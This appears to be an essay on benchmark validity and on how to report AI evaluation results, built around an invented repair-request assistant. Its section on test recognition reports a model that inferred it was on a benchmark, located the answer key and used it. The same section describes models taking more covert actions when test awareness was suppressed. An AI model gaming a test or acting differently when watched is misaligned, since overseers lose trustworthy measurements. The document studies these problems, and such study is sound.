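A test that measures the wrong property lacks construct validity. For example, if the builder scores politeness by counting the words "please" and "thank you", the rude reply "Thank you, please stop writing to us" would score well.

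External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. If the digital team writes all the test messages at its desks and people judge the replies carefully, the result may accurately measure how polite the model is to the team, but it may not hold for a tenant typing on a phone at midnight about a leaking ceiling.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark developers deal with construct validity. The researchers searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024 and found 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts then answered the same questions about each article. The review treats a benchmark as a chain from an abstract property to a claim about models. GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, illustrates the parts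 of this chain.

| Part | GSM8K | Result for the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Mathematical reasoning in several steps | 78.2% defined the property, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested |
| Task | Word problems with short answers | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks |
| Scoring | Exact match with the right answer | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
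| Claim | A higher score means better reasoning of this kind | 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity |

A claim based on a test score can be wrong if any step in the reasoning behind it is weak. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

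The percentages are approximate, because two experts who reviewed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.52). The review also depends on what the articles reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers gave no evidence of its validity.

### Which benchmarks agree with each other?

Comparing results from many models is a more direct check. Two tests of bias should rank models similarly, and a test of bias should agree less well with a test of reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or depended too much on the format of the answer, then compared the rankings on the other 48.

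Models often ranked differently on safety benchmarks that were meant to measure the same thing. For bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. A buyer who learns that a model came first on one bias benchmark therefore knows little about its rank on another. A word such as "bias" may cover several properties that need not rise together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are poor.

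Capability benchmarks agreed with each other but did not separate one capability from another. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Defenders of general scores would expect this if one broad ability drives most results, and the study did not control for such an ability. But a developer who reports separate "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores may be reporting much the same thing twice.

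The scoring method also influenced the rankings. In one analysis, sharing a language model judge strongly predicted agreement between two benchmarks, but sharing a subject did not.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, can measure reasoning ability instead of bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may reason badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model.

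Some benchmarks worked as their developers intended. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model rejects harmless requests. The main findings also held when Desai and colleagues separated models released before October 2024 from later ones.

A BBQ score is little help if the association wants to know whether its assistant labels requests from tenants with foreign names as less urgent. The builder could instead send the same requests under different names and compare the labels.

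### Generality for a particular user

Even a benchmark that measures the right property can mislead a particular user, because people have different tasks and describe them differently. Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, therefore define generality relative to the user. A system is only as general, for a given person, as it is effective on that person's tasks with that person's usual way of prompting. If a model can do a job but the user never finds the words that make it do so, the model is not general for that user. In symbols:

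Vₕ(M) = Σₜ Σₚ P(t | h) × P(p | t, h, M) × vₕ(M, t, p)

Here h is the user and M is the model. P(t | h) is the probability that the user needs task t, and P(p | t, h, M) is the probability that the user writes prompt p for it. The last term, vₕ(M, t, p), is the utility of the result to that user. The earlier definition by Dhar and colleagues averages a model's scores over tasks, whereas this one also averages over the prompts a person would write.

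In this invented example, a caretaker and a tenant use the same assistant. Each share is the product of the two probabilities.

| Task and prompt | Utility | Caretaker's share | Tenant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a leak with full details | 0.90 | 45% | 10% |
| Reports a leak with details missing | 0.40 | 5% | 60% |
| Asks about a job and gives its number | 0.95 | 45% | 5% |
| Asks about a job without its number | 0.50 | 5% | 25% |
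| Expected utility | | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The assistant is worth much more to the caretaker, although its reply to the same message is equally useful to both. A test that used only complete messages would give a result near 0.9, which would match the caretaker's experience fairly well.

Schellaert and colleagues treat utility as the benefit of using a system minus the user's effort and any harm from relying on a wrong or unsafe answer. The effort includes writing the prompt, extracting and checking the answer, and learning how the system behaves. The effort and harm can outweigh the benefit even when the answer is as good as the user's own work.

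How likely people are to send a given prompt depends on the model, because they learn what works. If the assistant always asks which room a leak is in, some tenants will start to name the room in their first message. A test built from last year's messages would then underestimate how well the assistant serves them.

Nobody could estimate these quantities for each of the association's tenants. Schellaert and colleagues accept averages over a group if evaluators specify the group. The builder's random sample of past messages reasonably approximates what tenants as a group ask and how they ask it, but it contains no information about how long tenants spend checking a reply or what happens if they follow bad advice.

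Several of the same researchers had already compared the effort of doing everyday tasks unaided with that of doing them through GPT-3, in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* (Casares, Loe and colleagues, 2022). They gave questionnaires to groups of 36 and 34 people and ran 432 prompts. They concluded that GPT-3 had a limited understanding of what people were asking for. GPT-3 is too old for this result to describe current models. The comparison with unaided work is still useful, because an assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time may save a tenant no time if a telephone call would have been quicker.

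### The same questions with and without people

To test how well a model's own score predicts its users' results, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, gave both the same 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. They collected answers from people alone, from two models alone, and from people who had discussed the question with one of the models. The main study recruited 650 online workers and paid them a small bonus for each correct answer. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message, but could otherwise use it as they liked.

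In many benchmark runs, the model must answer with a single letter. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by an average of 21 percentage points. The average difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer freely, a more realistic test format that still involves no people.

The gap between the two models changed more. When each model answered alone in free text, OpenAI's GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 25 points. Among people using the models, the lead was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first. A builder who pays for the stronger model because of its 25-point lead could find that users' results improve by much less.

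Chang and colleagues found two effects that help explain this. Participants worded some questions ambiguously, whereas the models tested alone received the full question and all the answer options. But participants noticed some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model, Llama, made more. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. People with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

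A model's accuracy on a question also poorly predicted how well people did on that question with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45. If people using the model had performed like the model alone, it would have been about 0.9.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from a user. The questions came from exams, so participants had no personal interest in the answers beyond the bonus. They could also copy a complete, well-written question. The gap between model and user might be wider when people have to describe their own problem, as a tenant with a leak does.

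### Trials in medicine

Many people already bring such problems to chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice for patients, cites a poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. It also cites a test on written cases in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases suitable for care at home. No patients took part, so the test cannot show whether people would have described their symptoms as fully as the written cases did, or whether they would have followed the advice.

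Randomised trials compare people who have a model with people who do not. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, against 32.4 per cent for those without one. For one rare disease, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model were right, compared with none of the others.

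*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a much larger trial, which measured what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan clinics treated 9,691 patients, and about half of the officers had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the model and 2.0 per cent of the others, which was not a significant difference.

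These results are compatible. The students had to name a disease, often one they did not know. The clinicians already treated most patients successfully, which left little room for improvement. After adjustment, the Kenyan data are consistent with anything from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds of failure to an 8 per cent increase, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Neither comparison included the model alone on the same cases, so the trials show what access to a model added for these users, but not how much of the model's knowledge did not reach them. The results also apply to students and clinicians, who know which symptoms to mention, while members of the public may not.

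### A trial in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments also want to know whether models could help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Models do well on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also requires practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

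| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The researchers combined the tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the data, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial benefit. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

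The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to complete the core tasks. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore provides little evidence that models make no difference.

Participants used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. Newer models may help more, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so the trial does not show whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

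*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on computer-based tasks, where access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself increased by a factor of about three and a half. The contrast between the two studies shows why one result should not be used in place of the other. However, because they used different tasks and measures, it cannot show how much of the difference was due to the physical work.

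### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to compare how the same applications perform on fixed tests and when people use them. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. Each kind of application went through three tests. In model testing, it answered a fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for its task and wrote their own prompts.

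NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Number of fixed prompts | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trips | 5 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television | 3 | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 8 | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

For applications A and B, the fixed prompts gave lower risk scores than field testing. For application C, they gave a score more than twice as high. A fixed test can therefore score risk too low or too high, so a builder cannot correct it by adding a safety margin. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications because each had a different task, so the table does not show that C was riskier than A.

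Part of the difference arises because the field-testing scores combine trained annotators' verdicts with users' questionnaire answers, whereas the fixed-prompt scores use only annotators' verdicts. Without the questionnaires, the field-testing scores would be 3.06, 3.58 and 3.56. The differences would still be in the same directions, but the one for application A would be larger.

The prompts probably explain much of the rest. All three television prompts were about *Friends*, while field testers could choose any series. The eight meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, someone with coeliac disease and someone with a nut allergy, and specified "the more raw, the better". Few people planning dinner would make all these requests in one conversation.

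The pilot used so few prompts that replacing one or two could change a score considerably. Its field testers also differed from ordinary users because they followed written instructions about the kind of task to attempt. The pilot is therefore better evidence that the three methods can disagree than of how much they usually disagree.

### When a model recognises a test

A model's output depends on everything in its prompt, including signs that the prompt belongs to a test. Such signs might be an oddly precise question, a fictional company or an instruction about the answer format. If these signs change the probabilities of the model's replies, the model will behave differently in the test than in use. This can happen whether or not the model is aware of anything in the way a person is.

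*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While working on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of the questions that they came from a benchmark. It worked out which one, found the answer key and used it, so the score no longer measured only research ability.

Models can often recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from evaluations and which came from real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

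This experiment measures whether a model can tell that a record comes from a test when asked, but the model might not consider that possibility unprompted while sorting repair requests. The result also depends partly on the records. Every model judged real conversations with Claude to be less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models.

Researchers can also look for unprompted signs that a model recognises it is being tested. In one evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, the model mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of the records. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic has also examined models' internal representations. It found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations whose users had agreed to their use for research. These figures come from different tests, but they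 suggest that a model may represent a situation as a test without mentioning it.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a model released in November 2026, mentioned being tested, both in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic. The rates were similar, except in an evaluation of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

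A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a safety result if it changes the behaviour under test. The best evidence comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour. Models took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced it. A good result in such a test may therefore be partly due to recognition. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that recognition is probably a collection of partly related phenomena, so no single measure of it is likely to be enough.

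Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Here P(test) is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions, and P(use) is its rate on the same tasks under conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and the acceptable limit is 10 per cent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 per cent, well over the limit.

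Repeating the same test cannot reveal how differently a model behaves in test-like and realistic cases. Suppose one model behaves well in every test-like case and in no realistic one, while another behaves well in half of each. If a test contains equal numbers of each kind of case and reports only the average, both models score 50 per cent. To show the difference, the evaluator has to report results for the two kinds of case separately.

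Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes signs of testing in the environment from signs of testing in the task itself. Evaluators can remove many of the signs in the environment, for example by using the same software as real users. Signs in the task may be unavoidable, because nobody yet gives models some of the high-stakes tasks that evaluators most want to test.

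Repair requests are ordinary tasks, so the association can make its tests very realistic. The assistant's builder may still have left obvious signs that they are tests, such as forty tenants who all live at 1 Test Street. To measure the effect of these signs, the builder could take 200 real requests, replace the personal details and run each request twice, once with the usual test address and once with a plausible one. If the assistant labelled 192 correctly with the test address and 178 with the plausible one (invented numbers), the usual test would overstate accuracy by seven percentage points. The builder should also score a sample of live replies, because even the plausible versions may contain signs that nobody has noticed.

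## How should a report describe the difference between what was tested and a user's task?

The association's housing manager has to decide whether the assistant may answer tenants, and will not read hundreds of test replies first. The manager will read a report, probably starting with a single score. That score depends on the messages, settings and scoring rules used in the test, and real use will differ from all of them to some extent. The builder should list these differences in the report and, where possible, work out how much each could change the result.

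### The contents of a scope statement

A scope statement briefly describes what a test result covers. The example below is for a smaller, simpler test than the association's full plan, and all its details are invented.

| What a reader needs | Entry for the repair-request assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Dated model version, named hosting provider, system prompt no. 14, temperature 0.3, database search switched on; run in November 2026 |
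| Tasks and users | 500 repair requests in English, which the digital team wrote from old job records; 400 were complete and 100 lacked a detail |
| Scorer | A surveyor, who passed a reply if the urgency label, the job in the database and the safety advice were all acceptable |
| Quantity estimated | Average share of acceptable first replies to requests like these |
| Uncertainty | 90%, with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 points either way |
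| Known differences from use | Tenants leave out details more often than the digital team did |
| Not tested | Messages in Somali, photographs, anything after the first reply, what tenants do with the advice |

A reader can misinterpret the score if any of these entries is missing. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so either number is misleading without the counting rule. In the association's case, a manager who didn't know that the 90 per cent covers only first replies might apply it to whole conversations.

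A platform's developer can fill in most of this table for its own tests, but only the builder can fill in the row on known differences. To do so, the builder needs the developer's results for each language and kind of task.

The builder should draft the scope before running the tests, because a builder who has already seen the results may be tempted to declare the worst ones out of scope. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to state what the definition covers and what it leaves out.

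### Correcting for a different mix of requests

The digital team wrote its test messages from job records that staff had tidied up, so most of the messages were complete. Suppose a month's trial with real tenants shows a very different mix.

| Kind of request | Success in tests | Share of tests | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Incomplete | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success | | 90% | 80% |

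To get the expected success rate in use, the builder multiplies the success rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of use and adds the results:

expected rate = Σₖ uₖ × sₖ = 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

Here uₖ is the share of users' requests that are of kind k, and sₖ is the success rate for that kind in the tests. The overall rate is ten points lower because tenants send more of the requests that the assistant fails more often. Its success rate on each kind of request is no lower than it was in the tests.

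The corrected figure also has a wider margin of error, about 5.5 points either way compared with 2.5 for the original score, because 60 per cent of the weight now falls on only 100 tests. Testing 200 complete and 300 incomplete messages would have given a margin of 3.3 points with the same total number of tests. The shares of use are estimates too, but they matter less here. If the builder estimated them from 200 tenants' messages, the 60 per cent could be wrong by about seven points, which would change the expected rate by less than two points.

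The calculation assumes that the success rate within each category is the same in real use as in the tests, which could easily be false. Suppose that two thirds of the incomplete test messages lacked one detail, with a success rate of 80 per cent, and the rest lacked several, with a success rate of 50 per cent. This gives the 70 per cent in the table. If only one third of tenants' incomplete messages lack one detail and the rest lack several, success on incomplete messages falls to 60 per cent and the overall rate to 74 per cent.

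The builder could also correct for this by using three categories instead of two, but each category would then contain fewer tests, and there may be further differences within it. A more direct check is to score a sample of replies to tenants' own incomplete messages. If about 70 per cent of them are acceptable, the assumption is reasonable for now.

### Bounding what nobody tested

Now suppose that the association takes over some homes from another landlord, and that a tenth of all messages are then in Somali. The other nine tenths have the same mix as before. The builder has no Somali tests and therefore no success rate to put into the calculation, but that rate must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. If v is the untested share of use and r is the expected rate for the rest, then:

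(1 − v) × r ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − v) × r + v

With v = 0.1 and r = 80 per cent, the overall rate lies between 72 per cent, if the assistant failed every Somali message, and 82 per cent, if it handled all of them well. Neither extreme is likely, but the tests provide no evidence for a narrower range. Allowing for the margin of error on the 80 per cent widens the range to about 67 to 87 per cent.

Testing even a few Somali messages would greatly narrow the range of 72 to 82 per cent. If the assistant passed 35 of 50 representative messages, the expected overall rate would be 79 per cent. The remaining uncertainty about Somali would add only about 1.3 points either way, because Somali makes up a tenth of use. The original range also does not show that the risk falls on Somali-speaking tenants. At the lower end, they would get no acceptable replies at all, and the association could hardly defend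 that by pointing to the average.

### Calculate, bound or name

Whether the builder can correct for a difference, bound its effect or only name it depends on the available data.

| Difference between the tests and use | What the report can do | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants leave out more details | Calculate the effect | Success rate and share of use for each kind of request |
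| The scorer makes mistakes | Calculate the effect | A sample that people have scored again |
| A tenth of messages are in Somali | Bound the effect | The share of messages in Somali |
| The tests are only a sample | Bound the effect, with 95% confidence | The number of independent tests |
| The developer may update the model | Name the difference | New tests after the update |
| Tenants may ignore safety advice | Name the difference | A study of what tenants do |

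For a scorer with known error rates, the calculation is:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of good replies that the scorer passes, and f is the share of bad replies it passes. Suppose a model judge passes 80 per cent of replies as polite, and people who rescore a sample find that it passes 98 per cent of polite replies and 20 per cent of rude ones. The true rate of polite replies is then (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or about 77 per cent. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the full set of replies as on the rescored sample.

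Bounds are informative only when the difference affects a limited share of use. A new model version could change every reply, so the bounds would be 0 and 100 per cent. In such cases the builder can only name the difference and, if possible, say which way it is likely to change the result. For example, the tests counted only first replies, but some tenants who get a poor reply will write again and get a better one, so the share who eventually get a good answer may be higher than the test result.

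Because the model and its users change, a result also needs a date. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls evaluation scores "perishable knowledge claims", proposes giving each result a stated period of validity. Ratings by crowd workers might be valid for weeks and a controlled study for months, while a formal proof would never expire. An expired result would be treated as uncertain rather than disproved, and would prompt a new test.

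The report should give an expiry date and name the events that would end its validity sooner. The date would protect the association against changes that nobody notices, such as an unannounced update by the hosting provider. Naming events is also necessary because a result can become out of date the day after the test if the builder changes the system prompt.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that a shared product name does not make results from one configuration evidence about a materially different one. If the association's assistant is still called "Repairs Helper" after a change of model, the earlier result of 90 per cent applies only to the assistant as it was before the change.

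### Three claims from the same results

The builder could summarise the invented results in several ways. A weak claim would be:

> The assistant is 90 per cent accurate.

The number is correct for the test, but most readers would take it as a prediction for tenants, and the expected rate for tenants is at least eight points lower. The claim also doesn't explain what counts as accurate. At the other extreme, an overcautious claim would be:

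> These results apply only to the 500 test messages. Nobody can conclude anything from them about how the assistant will perform for tenants.

This throws away useful evidence. The assistant failed on 30 per cent of incomplete requests and 5 per cent of complete ones, and a difference that large is likely to persist in some form among tenants. A manager who has to make a decision anyway may also ignore the disclaimer and use the 90 per cent. A well-bounded claim would be:

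> In November 2026, the assistant gave an acceptable first reply to 95 per cent of 400 complete English requests and 70 per cent of 100 incomplete ones. About 60 per cent of tenants' English requests are incomplete. If the assistant does as well on each kind of request in use as it did in the test, about 80 per cent of English requests will get an acceptable first reply, give or take 5.5 points. A tenth of all messages are in Somali, which we did not test. Depending on how many of those get an acceptable first reply, the overall rate should be between 72 and 82 per cent, or between 67 and 87 per cent allowing for sampling error. These figures do not apply to a new model version or system prompt.

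This is longer, but readers can check each step and replace any share they think is wrong. It also shows that the association can improve replies to incomplete requests and test Somali.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* uses an invented audit to show that the same results can support some conclusions, defeat others and leave the rest undecided. If the manager will accept any overall rate above 65 per cent, the results support going ahead. If the minimum is 90 per cent, they count against it. If the minimum is 75 per cent, the association needs more tests, and the Somali messages are an obvious place to start.

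Even if the rate were above the minimum, the association would still have to decide whether to launch the assistant. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, authorising a system also requires comparing it with the alternatives and considering the time needed for review, confidentiality, professional obligations and the consequences of errors. The association might launch an assistant that is right 80 per cent of the time if staff check its replies, or reject it if the telephone line already works better.

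An average also hides rare and serious failures, so dangerous requests need a separate claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets out a "claims ladder" of how many tests an evaluator needs for each kind of claim about harmful outputs. Current public benchmarks for such outputs have at most 2,100 items, which is enough for every claim on the ladder when the harm occurs once in 100 outputs, but only for the two weakest when it occurs once in 1,000. For rarer harms, an evaluator can state only an upper bound on how often they occur.

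In one example, a laboratory may claim only that the rate of harm is below one in 174, and it should report that bound instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs. By the formula for zero failures, the bound corresponds to about 520 tests. "No harmful outputs observed" would be equally true after five tests, so readers could not tell how many tests had been run. For the same reason, the association's builder should report that the failure rate on gas reports is probably below 1 per cent, based on 300 tests, instead of saying that the assistant never failed.

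### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance supports this kind of reporting, though mostly in general terms. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also asked for comments from people who use evaluation reports, such as business managers and procurement specialists. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

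According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), Practice 3.3 of the draft advises organisations to qualify their claims and avoid extending benchmark results beyond their intended scope. It also advises them to report confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as exact, and to document whether a benchmark measures the property of interest directly or by proxy. The association's claim is also qualified, but it is overcautious, so a useful report should attach numbers to its qualifications wherever the data allow.

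The researchers at Princeton University who commented on the draft support the practice and want it to go further. They advise evaluators not to present a single run as proof of reliable performance or assume that a more accurate model is also more reliable. They also want evaluators to specify whether a claim is about automation or about augmentation, in which a person remains involved. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time may be good enough to draft replies for staff but not to send them to tenants unchecked. The association should therefore add to its scope statement whether anyone will read the replies before tenants do.

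Other comments asked for tests closer to particular uses. In a submission led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and 17 other groups called for benchmarks for specific fields, including housing and lending, and for explicit civil rights requirements. A good housing benchmark would help the association choose a model, but the builder would still have to compare the benchmark's requests with those of the association's tenants.

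The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced models. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects the model and not a fault in the test.

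A developer cannot demonstrate external validity for every possible use of a general-purpose model, so it has to specify the conditions to which a result should extend. The International Network advises making the test resemble those conditions as far as is practical. If a model will serve customers, for example, the prompt format, conversation style and task difficulty should be close to those in real use. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret the results.

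### Evaluation Cards and the gaps in published results

Most published results lack some of the details a reader would need. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how many results do by building a system that gathers public results and presents them in a common format. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The format is based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy.

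Each card combines information about the model, the benchmark and the test run. It shows whether the settings are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can be compared with other results. Researchers and policy readers have separate views. Evaluators do not have to fill in every field, because the system collects what it can from existing sources.

A card also traces each score to its origin. For instance, it traces the claim that "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to the accuracy score that the company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced-mathematics part of the MATH-500 benchmark. A reader who saw only "MATH" might compare this score with one from different questions.

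Reuel and colleagues found large gaps in public reporting.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results that lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them | 96.5% |
| Median share of documentation fields completed for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark that only one party had reported | 98.2% |
| Groups of results from several organisations that differed by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

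Developers' own reports were the least complete. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' reports contained 16.6 per cent of them.

The first figure is strict because a report counts as incomplete if it omits even one setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Automatic collection may also have missed details that a developer published elsewhere. The last figure covers only the small minority of cases with more than one report, and these may not be typical. Still, it suggests that readers should not rely on a score from a single source, which is usually all they have.

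Even a complete card would describe only what the developer had tested, such as languages and settings, and would contain no information about the association's tenants. The association's builder would use it to fill in the first rows of a scope statement and to find out which success rates are available for reweighting.

### Releasing the result for every item

A developer's results would be much more useful to readers if they included the outcome of each test item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing this data should become the norm wherever it is legally and ethically feasible. A release would contain the items, the test conditions, the model's responses and the score for each response. Every benchmark run already produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating an average.

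The paper's main argument is about benchmark quality. For example, newer models generally score higher on MMLU-Pro than older models did on MMLU, although MMLU-Pro was designed to be harder. Researchers cannot tell from these averages whether the newer models are more capable, the questions have become too easy for them, or the answers were in their training data. They can investigate these explanations by checking which items each model gets right.

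Item-level results also help people with different needs. Suppose 70 per cent of the requests from a neighbouring landlord's tenants are complete. With the association's results for each kind of request, the landlord can calculate an expected rate of 87.5 per cent for a similar assistant. With the individual messages and scores, it could also group the requests differently, for example by the number of missing details, or leave out repairs it does not handle. The estimate still depends on the landlord using the same configuration and its tenants writing in a similar way.

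Full records can also show what kinds of failures occurred. Princeton's researchers examined transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation of the rules they had set, which the final accuracy scores did not show. NIST's draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting item-level results and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers consider transcripts a prerequisite for any meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

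To show that a standard format is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, but it acknowledges that no single research group could afford to collect and update such data across many benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms and checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have often not adopted them. This burden is a good reason to let software collect the details and not to demand a polished public dataset from a housing association, but it is a poor reason to leave out success rates by kind of request, which the builder already has.

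Publishing tenants' messages could breach their confidentiality, because the messages may mention illness, debt or who is at home. Removing names may not be enough, since a neighbour could recognise a household from a leak, a baby and the date of a plumber's visit. The association could instead publish counts for each kind of request with a few invented examples, and let an independent auditor examine the originals under a confidentiality agreement. Better tools may eventually make this easier. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is working with the non-profit organisation OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems without exposing confidential data.

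Once test items are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the models' scores will then overstate how well they handle new items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* considers this contamination manageable, and item-level data can help researchers detect it, but detection does not make the affected items useful again.

Evaluators can instead keep test items private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks. Readers also cannot judge whether hidden items resemble their own work or contain mistakes.

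A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to publish a representative sample of the items and scores by category for the whole set, then release the remaining items when it stops using them. The association's digital team, which wrote its 500 messages itself, might publish 50 and keep 450 for future tests. The neighbouring landlord could see from the 50 that they are tidier than the messages its own tenants send.
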